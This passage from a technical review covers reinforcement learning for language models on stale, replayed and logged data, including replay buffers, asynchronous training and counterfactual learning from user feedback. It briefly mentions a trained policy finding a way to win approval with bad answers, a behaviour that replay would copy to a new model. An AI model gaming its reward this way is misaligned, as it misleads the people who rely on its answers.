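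The policy and reward model both started from the 410-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of open models. Each run made 256 updates on 512 summaries each, about 131,000 summaries in all. The researchers measured success by win rate, the share of the policy's summaries that the gold model rated above a human-written one. The win rate was 25% before reinforcement learning. The researchers also measured how improbable the trained policy's summaries were under the starting model, as a proxy for KL divergence.

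Noukhovitch and colleagues first tested N from 1 to 64. At N = 64, the policy wrote new summaries only four times in the run. PPO's win rate fell as N rose, a decline they describe as logarithmic, but N = 2 did about as well as N = 1. Runs with different N lay along the same curve of win rate against KL, so stale data slowed the policy's progress without increasing the KL needed to reach a given win rate.

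The algorithm made a large difference. PPO was the best on fresh data but lost much of its advantage on stale data, as did a method using the leave-one-out baseline. Online DPO was the most robust to stale data. It generates two responses to a prompt, uses the reward model to pick the better one, and raises that response's probability relative to the other. At N = 4 it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL than its competitors, and at N = 64 it was the only method that still learned reasonably well. The researchers suspect that the contrast between the good and the bad response helps. Generating a second response is not enough by itself, because training the policy to imitate the better of two summaries was not robust to stale data.

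They also tested the leave-one-out method on old data with and without the correction. Its win rate fell to zero at N = 16 with no importance ratio, while a version with PPO's ratio and clip remained robust.

Larger policies tolerated stale data better. With online DPO, the 410-million-parameter policy ended far from the best results at N = 16 and N = 32, while the 2.8-billion-parameter policy came close to them even at N = 64. A larger reward model reduced over-optimisation but did not make the policy more tolerant of stale data.

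The researchers also tested one, two and three updates per minibatch, with N fixed at 1. At 410 million and 1 billion parameters, more updates gave a higher win rate from the same number of summaries. But at all three model sizes, including 2.8 billion, more updates led to a higher KL at the same win rate. This is plausibly because repeated updates fit peculiarities of the summaries in the minibatch, which changes the policy without improving it generally.

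Moving the policy further for the same gain matters in RLHF because it gives the policy more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A model supplied every reward, so the method reduced only the amount of generated text needed. The experiment did not measure how noise in real clicks would change the result.

### Training on responses one step old

Since N = 2 reduces quality very little, asynchronous training should also lose little quality if its responses are only one update old. Each response is still used only once, so asynchronous training saves only waiting time.

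Noukhovitch and colleagues built such a system with online DPO. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model on four processors, it reached the same win rate 25% faster than fully synchronous training. Part of that gain came from generating text with a specialised library, while the synchronous version used a much slower general-purpose tool.

This difference disappeared in a larger test. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B as a general chatbot, with a reward model based on judgments from GPT-4o. Both versions used the same fast library, with one processor for generation and seven for training. GPT-4o preferred each version's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, up from 31.8% before reinforcement learning.

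The paper reports a speed-up of about 40%, but its training times are inconsistent. An appendix lists 213 minutes for synchronous training and 154 for asynchronous, which is 28% less time, or 38% more work per hour. A table in the main text lists 230 and 142, which would be 38% less time. The measured step times support the smaller saving. Generation took 21 seconds and training 33 when they alternated, so running them together could at best cut a step from 54 seconds to 33. In practice a step took 39 seconds, because the two processes slowed each other down and had to exchange parameters.

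The saving depends on how closely generation time and training time match. With PPO, where updating the critic adds to the training time, the asynchronous run took 446 minutes instead of 507, only 12% less, with almost the same win rate. On school mathematics with automatically checked answers, asynchronous training of a one-billion-parameter model took 129 minutes instead of 218, and the model solved slightly more problems (52.6% against 52.2%).

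When training is slower than generation, the processors that generate samples are idle part of the time. Noukhovitch and colleagues used that time to generate four summaries per prompt instead of two, then trained only on the best and the worst. The clearer contrast let them halve the number of updates, and training ran 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous version. The policy again ended with a higher KL for the same win rate.

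Asynchronous training has since become standard. Of the 16 open libraries that Hugging Face surveyed in March 2026, four could work exactly one batch ahead, and nine allowed a longer queue with a fixed limit. Open Instruct adopted the one-step method and keeps it as the default, but uses eight steps in production. Several libraries add truncated importance weights as a second safeguard.

### How many passes developers make

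OpenAI's InstructGPT, from 2022, split each batch of 512 responses into eight minibatches and made a single pass over them. Lambert says that one to four updates per batch is common and that PPO and GRPO often use just one, in which case clipping has no effect. Tülu 3, an open model family from 2024, used four PPO iterations per batch for its versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion to keep training stable. Noukhovitch and colleagues' result on policy size may therefore not hold generally, since their largest policy in that test had 2.8 billion parameters.

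In reports from 2025 and 2026, the number of updates per batch ranges from one to more than a thousand. GSPO's developers made four, DAPO and MiniMax-M1 used 16, and *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that makes 1,024, each on a different minibatch. Several updates per batch can still use each response only once if each update uses a separate minibatch, as when GSPO makes four updates on four different quarters of a batch. The practice is therefore compatible with the claim by Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Stop Reusing*, that production systems have overwhelmingly gone back to using each response once. Researchers still make full extra passes over a batch, as in the four-epoch run in *Knowing When to Ask*.

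The strongest case for a single update comes from recent work on long reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, trained a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with PPO. Their earlier runs, with 2 to 16 updates per batch, failed, as the policy became either almost deterministic or steadily more random. With one update per batch, both problems lessened and training stayed stable for hundreds of steps. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of reuse, because the single update also averaged over the whole batch, which reduced noise as well as staleness.

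Miao and colleagues compared reuse with single use more directly, on six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and on tasks with automatically checked results. Repeated updates made the models learn much faster at first, but performance then fell sharply. Single-use training did not collapse even over its full length, which suggests that reuse caused the collapse, rather than the number of updates alone.

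Their explanation starts with the fact that PPO's objective does not clip high ratios when the advantage is negative. Suppose a token in a rejected answer had a probability of 0.0001 when the policy wrote it, and updates elsewhere in the batch have since raised this to 0.001. Its ratio is 10 and its advantage is negative, so it stays in the update with ten times its normal weight. Because a language model's vocabulary is large, long responses contain many such improbable tokens, and a few of them can dominate an update. Lambert notes that verl, a widely used library, limits this effect by default with a second clip at a ratio of 3.

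Miao and colleagues track the damage with the average of the squared ratios. When the ratios average 1, this equals the batch size divided by the effective sample size, so it rises as the update depends on fewer tokens. The model's output layer turns its internal state into token probabilities. They proved that a sudden jump in this layer's gradient implies a rise in the average, provided other factors such as the advantages stay within bounds. In their experiments, the output layer's parameters began to change abruptly just as performance fell, while earlier layers stayed stable.

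The method chooses the number of updates per batch during training by tracking the size of the output layer's gradient. When the gradient is far larger than its recent values, the method discards the update and moves on to a new batch. It matched or beat single-use training while needing up to 2.93 times fewer responses and up to 2.14 times less time. A program checked every answer, so the saving was in generated responses rather than human feedback.

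Repeated passes over a batch seem to require some limit on how far the policy drifts. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) tested four epochs per batch on small synthetic tasks. PPO, GRPO and the paper's own method, all of which limit or anchor the policy's movement, remained fairly stable. DG, a policy-gradient method with no importance ratios and no such limit, did worse with four epochs than with one in seven of eight settings. On one task, copying a sequence in reverse, its final error was 48.3% with four epochs and 2.0% with one.

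## Replay buffers: keeping responses across many updates

Extra passes reuse a batch only until the next one arrives, whereas a replay buffer keeps responses for longer, so training can draw on them repeatedly as new ones are added. Lin described the technique in 1992, and DQN, the DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games, made it standard in reinforcement learning in 2015.

Language-model developers have mostly not used replay buffers. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because other kinds of reinforcement learning need resource-intensive interaction with an environment, whereas a language model only has to run. That argument is weaker for long responses, and weaker still for a model that acts while it answers. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search assistant that writes eight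 responses to each of 128 prompts, with up to five searches per response, so one batch can require over 5,000 searches.

### What the buffer holds

With a buffer, the software company's training cycle would run as follows:

1. The policy answers customers, and their clicks become rewards. For each answer, the company stores the prompt, the text, the reward, the probability of every token under the policy that wrote it, and the number of the latest update, which later gives the answer's age.
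2. Training draws a batch from the buffer, often with a guaranteed share of new answers.
3. The algorithm computes importance weights from the stored and current token probabilities and makes an update.
4. The answers go back into the buffer, where later batches may draw them again.
5. When the buffer is full, or an answer passes an age limit, the company deletes the oldest ones.

Without the stored probabilities, the company would have to keep every old version of the policy to compute the weights.

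Stored responses can replace new ones or add to them. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (2025) saves generation by producing only a fraction of each batch and filling the rest with recent responses from the buffer. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep the whole fresh batch and add stored responses to it. This saves no generation per update, so any benefit has to come from better updates. Their buffer deletes responses past an age limit and prefers those with large positive or negative advantages. On five mathematics benchmarks and three sizes of Qwen3 model, their method beat both GRPO and plain replay.

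### How often to use each response

Reusing a response avoids generating a new one, but it makes the training data older and less varied. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* (Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues, 2026) treats this trade-off as an optimisation problem. *RL Experience Replay* (2026), third-party notes on the paper, gives the formulas.

Suppose each update trains on B responses from a buffer of N, and R new responses enter the buffer per update. Each response then stays for x = N/R updates, called the staleness horizon, and training uses it y = B/R times on average. Generating a response takes μ times as much compute as training on it, where μ no longer denotes the logging policy. The compute for one update is therefore proportional to B + μR.

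The notes give the variance of an update as

$$\sigma^2(x)\left(\frac{1}{B}+\frac{1}{N}+\frac{\rho}{R}\right)$$

Here σ²(x) is the variance from a single response, which grows with the staleness horizon. The term 1/B shrinks with larger batches, and 1/N shrinks with a larger and so more varied buffer. The last term accounts for correlation between the errors of stored responses, with strength ρ, which arises because earlier responses influenced the policy that generated later ones.

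Multiplying cost by variance gives the compute needed for a given precision:

$$\sigma^2(x)\,(\mu+y)\left(\frac{1}{y}+\frac{1}{x}+\rho\right)$$

For a fixed x, this is smallest at

$$y^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu}{\rho+1/x}}$$

If generation takes four times as much compute as training (μ = 4), ρ is 0.1, and responses stay in the buffer for 10 updates, the best reuse is √(4/0.2) = √20, or about 4.5 uses per response. With batches of 512, each update would need only about 115 new responses, and the buffer would hold about 1,150.

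The exact number of uses per response matters little. Leaving out σ², which is the same for every y, the product is 6.0 at one use, 4.2 at two, 3.6 at 4.5, 4.2 at ten and 6.0 at twenty. A developer who is wrong by a factor of two in either direction still gets most of the reduction. The best number of uses grows with the square root of the compute needed for generation, so it only doubles if generation takes four times as much compute.

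A longer horizon helps only if old responses stay informative. With the same μ and ρ, and the best y in each case, keeping responses for 20 updates is better than keeping them for 10 if σ² rises by less than 14%. Neither σ² nor ρ is known before training, and the derivation assumes very small updates, so the formula is more useful for judging which way to adjust a buffer than for choosing its initial settings.

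Arnal, Cabannes and colleagues used a simple buffer that deletes the oldest responses first and draws from the rest at random. Training Qwen2.5-7B on MATH, a set of competition problems, they reached the same accuracy with up to about 40% less compute. (The worked example also gives 40%, but this is a coincidence.) Replay did slightly worse per update, but it saved compute overall because each update took less compute.

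In the notes' example with eight processors, replay lets an operator use five for generation and three for training instead of six and two. If the original split kept both groups fully busy, training would now use each response 1.8 times on average, much less than in the example above.

Larger buffers made learning slower but steadier, and some runs reached a higher peak accuracy. Replay also improved pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, for k above 1. This suggests the policy kept more varied solutions, perhaps because older responses broadened the data it learned from.

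Theory from outside language modelling also favours reuse. In *Reusing Trajectories in Policy Gradients Enables Fast Convergence*, Montenegro and colleagues (2025) analysed RT-PG, which combines new and past trajectories using importance weights. Ordinary policy gradients need a number of trajectories proportional to 1/ε² to come within tolerance ε of a point where the gradient vanishes. If RT-PG reuses all past trajectories, the number grows only as 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance then takes about twice as many trajectories instead of four times as many. But the result relies on the weights of whole trajectories staying moderate, which they rarely do for long responses.

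### Choosing what to replay

Researchers working on games often use prioritised replay, which samples the most informative items more often. Ma and colleagues found that this fails with language models unless the priority also falls with age. A response with a large reward keeps its high priority long after the policy has changed, so old responses eventually dominate the batches.

Their method, FreshPER, multiplies the priority by a factor that decays exponentially:

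$$\text{priority}=(|r|+\epsilon)\,e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

Here r is the reward, Δ is the number of updates since the policy generated the response, and ε is a small constant that keeps every priority above zero. With τ = 500, the priority halves about every 347 updates. A response with reward 3 that is 1,000 updates old has a priority of 0.41, while one with reward 1 that is 100 updates old has a priority of 0.82.

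Ma and colleagues justify the exponential with the effective sample size. They show that n stored responses are worth at most n·e^(−D) fresh ones, where D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the one that generated them. If D grows steadily with each update, the value of a stored response falls exponentially with age. Developers have to tune τ because steady growth is a rough assumption.

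The results below are the best scores reached during training, with Qwen2.5 models:

| Task and model size | No replay | Priority, no age decay | Priority with age decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered by searching, 7B | 50.8% | 33.6% | 74.2% |
| AIME competition mathematics, 7B | 20.5% | 16.8% | 24.2% |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle scored from −1 to 3, 0.5B | 0.49 | −0.91 | 2.30 |
| FrozenLake, a maze shown as images, 3B | 27.0% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
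| Geometry questions with diagrams, 3B | 47.5% | 44.7% | 48.1% |

Both replay methods made two extra updates after each update on fresh data, so the extra training may explain part of their gain over no replay, but it cannot explain the gap between the last two columns. The choice of τ mattered a lot in Sokoban, where the best score fell from 2.30 at τ = 500 to 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500, about as bad as no decay. In a text version of FrozenLake, τ = 1,000 worked better than 500. Replay did not help on school mathematics, which the model could already do, or on a very easy navigation task.

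*RePO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) keeps a separate history of responses for each prompt. When a prompt comes up again, the policy generates eight new responses and the algorithm adds eight old ones, which may be the most recent, those with the highest rewards, or a group whose rewards vary widely. GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose responses all have the same reward, because all the advantages are then zero, so old responses with varied rewards can supply a signal that the new ones lack.

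On seven mathematics benchmarks, RePO raised the average score of Qwen3-1.7B from 39.5 to 43.6. The gain was much larger for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 17.4 to 35.8, but most of it reflects a poor baseline. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, reached 30.9 with the same model and no replay, and adding replay raised its score only to 32.2. RePO also needed 15% more compute than GRPO for Qwen3-1.7B, because it still generated as many responses as GRPO did.

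Computing advantages separately for old and new responses raised Qwen3-1.7B's score to 43.6, from 27.2 with a shared average. One likely reason is that an improving policy's new responses tend to have higher rewards than its old ones, so with a shared average, new responses get higher advantages partly because they are recent.

### Limiting the influence of old responses

Carelessly reusing even very recent responses can harm training. *ReFlow* (Tian, Su and colleagues, 2026) first tried filling a fixed fraction of each batch with responses from the previous step. Qwen3-4B learned mathematics more slowly and ended with a lower score.

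The ReFlow training system limits replay in three ways. Replayed responses can make up at most half of a batch, each has half the normal weight, and all responses in the buffer must come from the current or previous version of the policy. When half the batch is replayed, replayed responses thus account for a third of the update. Their share falls when enough new responses are available.

The paper gives a simple reason for including some old data. Suppose that fresh and replayed responses each give a gradient estimate with variance 1, and that the replayed one also has a squared bias of 2. If replay has a share a of the update, the expected squared error is

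$$(1-a)^2+a^2(1+2)$$

With no replay, the error is 1. A replay share of one quarter lowers it to 0.75, and a share of one half returns it to 1. A small share of biased data therefore improves the estimate, because it averages out some of the noise in the fresh data while adding little bias.

Tian and colleagues measured 1.19 to 2.06 times the throughput of existing systems on mathematics with Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and 1.07 to 1.92 times on a coding task with models of 4 to 14 billion. The final training rewards were comparable. Throughput here counts every token the training processors handle, including replayed ones, so it overstates the amount of new learning. But the 8-billion-parameter model also reached the same rewards in substantially less time on mathematics. Some of the speed came from better scheduling and moving processors between generation and training,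 and the experiments do not isolate replay's contribution.

Other methods tolerate much older data. Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, do without importance weights altogether. Their algorithm, OAPL, starts from a KL penalty that keeps the policy near π_log, the policy that wrote the stored responses. The best policy under this penalty has a known form, and OAPL fits the current policy to it by minimising

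$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y\mid x)}-\big(r(x,y)-V(x)\big)\right)^2$$

V is a kind of average reward for the prompt, computed as β times the logarithm of the mean of e^(r/β) over the prompt's stored responses. Suppose two of eight responses are correct and β is 1. Then V is 0.36, and the target is to make each correct response 1.9 times as probable as before and each incorrect one 0.7 times as probable, which would raise the share of correct responses from 25% to about 48%. Once the policy reaches this target, the loss is zero and further passes over the same responses have no effect. By contrast, uncorrected reuse with a baseline kept updating the two-response policy at full strength.

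On three mathematics competitions, OAPL outperformed GRPO with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, although OAPL replaced the generating policy only every 50 updates and GRPO's data were at most one update old. Training was also stable with an interval of 100 updates. In a coding test with a 14-billion-parameter model, the interval was about 400 updates. OAPL matched or slightly exceeded DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point with a variant of GRPO, and used about 200,000 responses compared with DeepCoder's 650,000. The researchers chose the best of four checkpoints using the test problems, which favours their method a little. OAPL empties its buffer whenever it replaces the generating policy, so it never mixes responses from several old versions.

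*Prosperity before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2025) kept the importance weights but changed the rule for excluding tokens. Its method, M2PO, limits the second moment of the weights, which a few extreme tokens can dominate, and excludes only as many tokens as needed to stay within that limit. With data at least 256 updates old, M2PO matched the accuracy of on-policy training across six models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and eight reasoning benchmarks. It excluded 0.06% of tokens, compared with 1.22% under ordinary clipping.

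### When replay collapses

*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, November 2026) seems at first to contradict all this. The researchers saved every response from a complete training run, then returned to the original model and repeated the run on the saved data, with the same updates, rewards and batch order. If computer arithmetic were exact, this would reproduce the original run, because each batch would train the same policy that had generated it.

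The repeated run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems with MaxRL, an algorithm like REINFORCE that gives hard prompts more weight. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose briefly, then fell almost to zero by step 100. Importance weights capped at 2 delayed the collapse until about step 600. In a smaller model trained on school mathematics, the KL divergence from the original policy grew by several orders of magnitude as accuracy fell.

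Sheng and colleagues trace the instability to the baseline. Let π_t be the policy that wrote a batch, π̂ the policy now training on it, and p the share of π_t's responses that are correct. Write π_t⁺ for the distribution of the correct responses alone. With reward 1 for a correct response, 0 for an incorrect one and a baseline of p, the replayed update is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_t}\big[(r-p)\nabla\log\hat\pi(y)\big]=p\,\nabla\Big[-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t^{+}\,\|\,\hat\pi)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\,\|\,\hat\pi)\Big]$$

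The first term comes from the reward and pulls π̂ towards the correct responses. The second comes from the baseline and pushes π̂ away from the policy that generated the batch, whether or not this improves π̂'s answers. This push is zero while the two policies are identical, as it should be for a baseline. But a rounding error is enough to make them differ, and the push can then increase the difference with every update.

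In the two-response example, the total update for a batch collected at p = 0.5 was always 0.25, but the balance between pull and push changes. At the start, the update is all pull. When the replaying policy gives A 90% of the time, the pull is 0.05 and the push is 0.20, and at 99% they are 0.005 and 0.245. With only two responses, moving away from the old policy happens to mean giving the better one more often. A language model can move away from its old policy in many other ways, and most of them make it worse.

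### Recovering a run by imitation

Sheng and colleagues propose maximum likelihood replay, which discards the rewards and trains the model to imitate every saved response, correct or not. Maximising the probability of the saved responses minimises D_KL(π_t‖π̂), the same quantity that the baseline term increases, so the update corrects small deviations instead of enlarging them.

With one such update per batch, in the original order, the new model closely followed the original's progress. Over 1,000 steps and four benchmarks, the average gap was between 0.2 and 1.1 percentage points. On a set of logic puzzles, the original run had raised accuracy from 2% to 70%, and the new model recovered almost all of that gain. The final scores also matched when GRPO or REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline had produced the archive.

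Imitating wrong answers works here because each batch comes from a slightly better policy than the one before. The original rewards shaped the responses, so the archive reflects those rewards even though it doesn't include them.

The order of the batches therefore matters, even when each model sees every response exactly once. When the researchers presented the archive backwards, accuracy on MATH-500 climbed from 57% to about 70% within 100 updates because the model saw the best responses first. It then fell back to 57% as the batches became older and worse. In random order, accuracy levelled off between these two values.

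This suggests that the early batches may be unnecessary for the final result. Sheng and colleagues trained the original model for 200 updates on only the last batch, which contained 4,096 responses, or 0.1% of the archive. The average gap between its MATH-500 score and the score at the end of the original run fell from 7.9 percentage points to 0.7. On the logic puzzles, 500 updates left a gap of 0.9 points. One batch was not always enough. On school mathematics, a 360-million-parameter model was still 5.2 points short after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last five and 0.9 after the last fifty.

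A batch from late in training can also train a different model. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored about as well on two mathematics benchmarks after training on the larger model's last batch as it did after training on fresh responses from the finished model. The earlier *RLEP* (2025) used a related approach. It collects responses from a finished run, then restarts training from the beginning and mixes them with new responses.

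### Why buffers can work where the archive failed

In most of the successful experiments, the policy kept writing new responses during training. If an update made the policy worse, its next responses contained the errors, and their low rewards helped to correct it. In the archive experiment, the model wrote nothing during training, so its own errors never appeared in the data. ReFlow guarantees at least half a batch of unused responses for every update. New responses are not always enough, though. Ma and colleagues' buffer without age decay also had them and still did worse than no replay.

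If the baseline is b instead of p, the push in the decomposition has weight b, while the pull keeps weight p. A lower baseline weakens the push, a baseline of zero removes it, and a negative baseline turns it into attraction towards the old policy. This agrees with the earlier theoretical advice to use a low baseline for old data, and with a report in *RL Experience Replay* that Asymmetric REINFORCE learned more steadily than GRPO when responses were reused many times. OAPL prevents the drift differently, by giving each stored response a fixed target.

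The failures in Sheng and colleagues' experiments may also be unusually severe. They occurred with MaxRL, which divides each prompt's update by p, the policy's success rate on that prompt. For a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, this makes the update ten times as strong as in REINFORCE and three times as strong as in GRPO. The replayed updates also lacked PPO's clip, which would have stopped some tokens' probabilities from moving further. Replaying the original updates worked in one experiment, where an image classifier chose among 1,000 labels and the archive contained 1,024 samples per image. The classifier's accuracy stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original run's, but long responses leave much more room for drift than a single label does.

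### What may change with human judgements

In nearly all these experiments, a program checked the answers or a game supplied the score. Reusing a stored reward therefore didn't make it less accurate, and only the response became outdated.

When feedback comes from people's clicks, reusing responses also repeats every mistaken click, and prioritised replay can make this worse. If customers accept 95% of answers to a prompt, an accepted answer has an advantage of 0.05 and a rejected one has an advantage of −0.95. A buffer that samples in proportion to the absolute value of the advantage would replay each rejection 19 times as often as each acceptance, even if most of those rejections were accidental.

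Paying people to judge responses makes reuse more worthwhile. If it makes each new response a hundred times as expensive, μ in the earlier example rises from 4 to 400, and the best number of uses rises from 4.5 to about 45. But none of these experiments measured ρ with human judgements. If ρ were 1 instead of 0.1, the best number of uses would fall to 19. The formula also doesn't account for changes in people's preferences while their old judgements are in the buffer.

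A reward model can rescore stored responses with little compute. RePO's algorithm recomputes the reward each time it draws an old response. With direct human feedback, the company would have to pay for a new rating or rely on the original one.

Maximum likelihood replay needs no rewards, so mistaken clicks can affect it only through the run that produced the archive. But it copies everything the original policy learned in that run, so if that policy had found a way to win approval with bad answers, a model trained on its last batch of responses would learn to do the same.

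## Learning from the logs of a deployed system

A company with a deployed assistant builds up a log of old responses by running it. Each entry in the log contains a prompt x, the response y that the customer saw, and a reward r based on the customer's reaction.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020) recommends updating the policy later from such a log rather than live after each reaction. Some users give malicious or unrepresentative feedback, and a live system could learn from it before anyone noticed. The paper's example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users led it to post offensive messages. With a log, the company can remove abusive entries, train a candidate policy, test it, and keep the old policy if the candidate is worse.

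### Inverse propensity scoring

A log may cover months, so many of its responses come from earlier versions of the policy. The standard correction is inverse propensity scoring. A propensity is the probability μ(y|x) with which the logging policy gave the response, and training maximises

$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\mu(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

The ratio is the importance weight of a whole response. Its denominator is the response's propensity, which is the probability the deployed model gave that response when it was sampled, so the company should store the propensity with each response, as in a replay buffer.

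The correction works only if the logging policy had some chance of giving every response that the new policy might give. Many products break this condition by design. A translation service usually shows its most likely translation every time, since any other would probably be worse. This is called deterministic logging, and the propensity is 1 for the response shown and 0 for all others.

Suppose the company's assistant always gave answer A to a question about refunds, and 60% of customers accepted it. Answer B might have pleased 90% of them or 10%, and the log would look the same either way. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence cite proofs from 2008 and 2010 that learning from such logs is impossible in general. An assistant that samples its responses, like the one in the running example, can give both answers, so its log can show how customers respond to each.

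The logs of an assistant that always gives the same answer to each question can still be partly useful for learning, because answers to different questions share words. The assistant may write "refund" in some answers and "store credit" in others, and customers' reactions then provide some information about which term suits which context. Researchers call this implicit exploration.

### Training without alternatives

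When every propensity is 1, the weight is simply the new policy's probability. The objective becomes

$$\hat V_{\text{DPM}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$$

and its name is deterministic propensity matching. Take a log with two prompts, where the response to the first earned a reward of 0.9 and the response to the second earned 0.1. The objective is (0.9π₁ + 0.1π₂)/2. It rises with both probabilities and is greatest when both equal 1, so training teaches the policy to always give the second response, which the customer disliked. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation*, proved that this happens for any log with positive rewards, and that storing true propensities does not prevent it.

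Self-normalisation divides by the total probability of the logged responses:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}(\pi)=\frac{\sum_t r_t\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_t \pi(y_t\mid x_t)}$$

With both probabilities at 0.5, this gives a value of 0.5. Raising both to 1 leaves the value at 0.5, so making every logged response more likely does not improve it. If π₁ is 1 and π₂ falls to 0.1, the value rises to 0.91/1.1, or about 0.83. Training therefore lowers the probability of the second response.

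The gradient shows why:

$$\nabla \hat V_{\text{SN}}=\sum_t \frac{\pi(y_t\mid x_t)}{\sum_u \pi(y_u\mid x_u)}\,\big(r_t-\hat V_{\text{SN}}\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x_t)$$

The current weighted average reward acts as a baseline, and it changes during training. If a third prompt is added whose response earned 0.8, and the probabilities are equal, the average is 0.6, so training at first makes this response more likely. Once the average passes 0.8, training makes it less likely. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler proved that the objective reaches its maximum when the responses with the highest reward in the log have any probability above zero, however small, and all other logged responses have zero probability. Stopping training early can keep the 0.8 response from losing its probability, but the objective should not put a good response at risk.

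The denominator sums over the whole log, so recomputing it for every update of a large neural network takes too much computation. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence describe a one-step-late version that computes the denominator with slightly older parameters and treats it as a constant. A constant denominator only rescales the update, so in the two-prompt example each one-step-late update would still raise both probabilities. Any benefit from this version probably comes from changing the size of the updates.

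A simpler option is to subtract a fixed baseline. With the average reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the rewards become +0.4 and −0.4, so training raises π₁ and lowers π₂. The objective contains the probability rather than its logarithm, so the downward push on π₂ fades as π₂ approaches zero, whereas in uncorrected REINFORCE it continues.

Neither remedy determines what replaces the bad response. The freed probability may go to a response that is even worse, and the log contains nothing that would prevent this. The doubly robust objective fills the gap with a reward model r̂ trained on the same log:

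$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\big(r_t-\hat r(x_t,y_t)\big)\,\pi(y_t\mid x_t)+\sum_{y}\hat r(x_t,y)\,\pi(y\mid x_t)\Big]$$

Suppose the reward model predicts 0.2 for the second prompt's logged response, which earned 0.1, and 0.7 for an alternative that no customer has seen. If the policy gives these responses 60% and 40% of the time, the first term is (0.1 − 0.2) × 0.6 = −0.06 and the second is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.40, for a total of 0.34. This equals 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4, which uses the observed reward for the logged response and the predicted reward for the alternative. Training now moves probability to the alternative, which is an improvement only if the prediction of 0.7 is roughly right.

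The name comes from the version with true propensities, which is correct on average if either the propensities or the reward model is correct. With deterministic logging, that guarantee depends on the reward model alone. Like other uses of a reward model, the method reduces the number of judgements needed but not the number of responses.

| Objective | Response that earned 0.9 | Response that earned 0.1 | Remaining problem |
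|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic propensity matching | Rises to 1 | Rises to 1 | Reinforces bad responses |
| Full self-normalisation | Rises, but any probability above 0 is enough | Falls to 0 | Eventually drops all but the best-rewarded responses |
| Baseline of 0.5 | Rises to 1 | Falls to 0 | Leaves open what replaces the bad response |
| Doubly robust | Rises unless the model predicts more for another response | Gives way to the response with the best predicted reward | Errors in the reward model |

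Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017) tested these ideas by simulation in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*. They adapted a German–English translation system to TED talks and replaced human ratings with BLEU, which measures a translation's overlap with a human one on a scale of 0 to 100. The system started at 22.76, and tuning on human translations brought it to 25.58. Self-normalised training on the log raised the starting score by 0.67 points, and the doubly robust objective raised it by 1.41. A variant that scales the reward model's influence to reduce variance raised it by 2.02, about 70% of the gain from tuning on human translations.

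The reward model's predictions were off by 15 points for a typical translation, but their average was off by only 0.67, so a model that predicts individual translations poorly can still help. When the researchers repeated the experiment with sampled translations, the best method gained 2.09 points, only slightly more than the 2.02 with deterministic logging. Implicit exploration under deterministic logging therefore seems to have been enough here. However, the simulated ratings lacked the noise of human ratings, and the system was a linear model far simpler than today's.

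### Early trials with real users

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) used real user judgements. Their parser turned questions about places, such as how many hotels there are in Paris, into queries for the OpenStreetMap database. Few people can read these queries, and an answer such as 951 hotels is hard to check. The researchers therefore converted each query into plain statements about details such as the town and the type of place, and users marked each statement as right or wrong. This gave separate rewards for different parts of a query.

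Nine users judged one query for each of about 1,000 questions. They took 16.4 seconds per query on average, or roughly four and a half hours in total. The starting parser's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 57.45%. Training only on the 531 queries that users marked as entirely correct raised it to 57.79%, which was not a significant improvement. Deterministic propensity matching raised it to 58.04%, and combining the one-step-late method with rewards for parts of queries raised it to 58.44%.

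With 22,765 simulated judgements, the same combination reached 64.41%. This log was 23 times as large and contained no mistakes, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more feedback from that of cleaner feedback. Partial rewards helped in both cases because they let the parser learn from the correct parts of a wrong query.

The e-commerce company eBay had a much larger log. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used 69,412 product titles that eBay had translated from English into Spanish and that shoppers had rated with one to five stars. Their own model, which had never seen product titles in training, gave these results:

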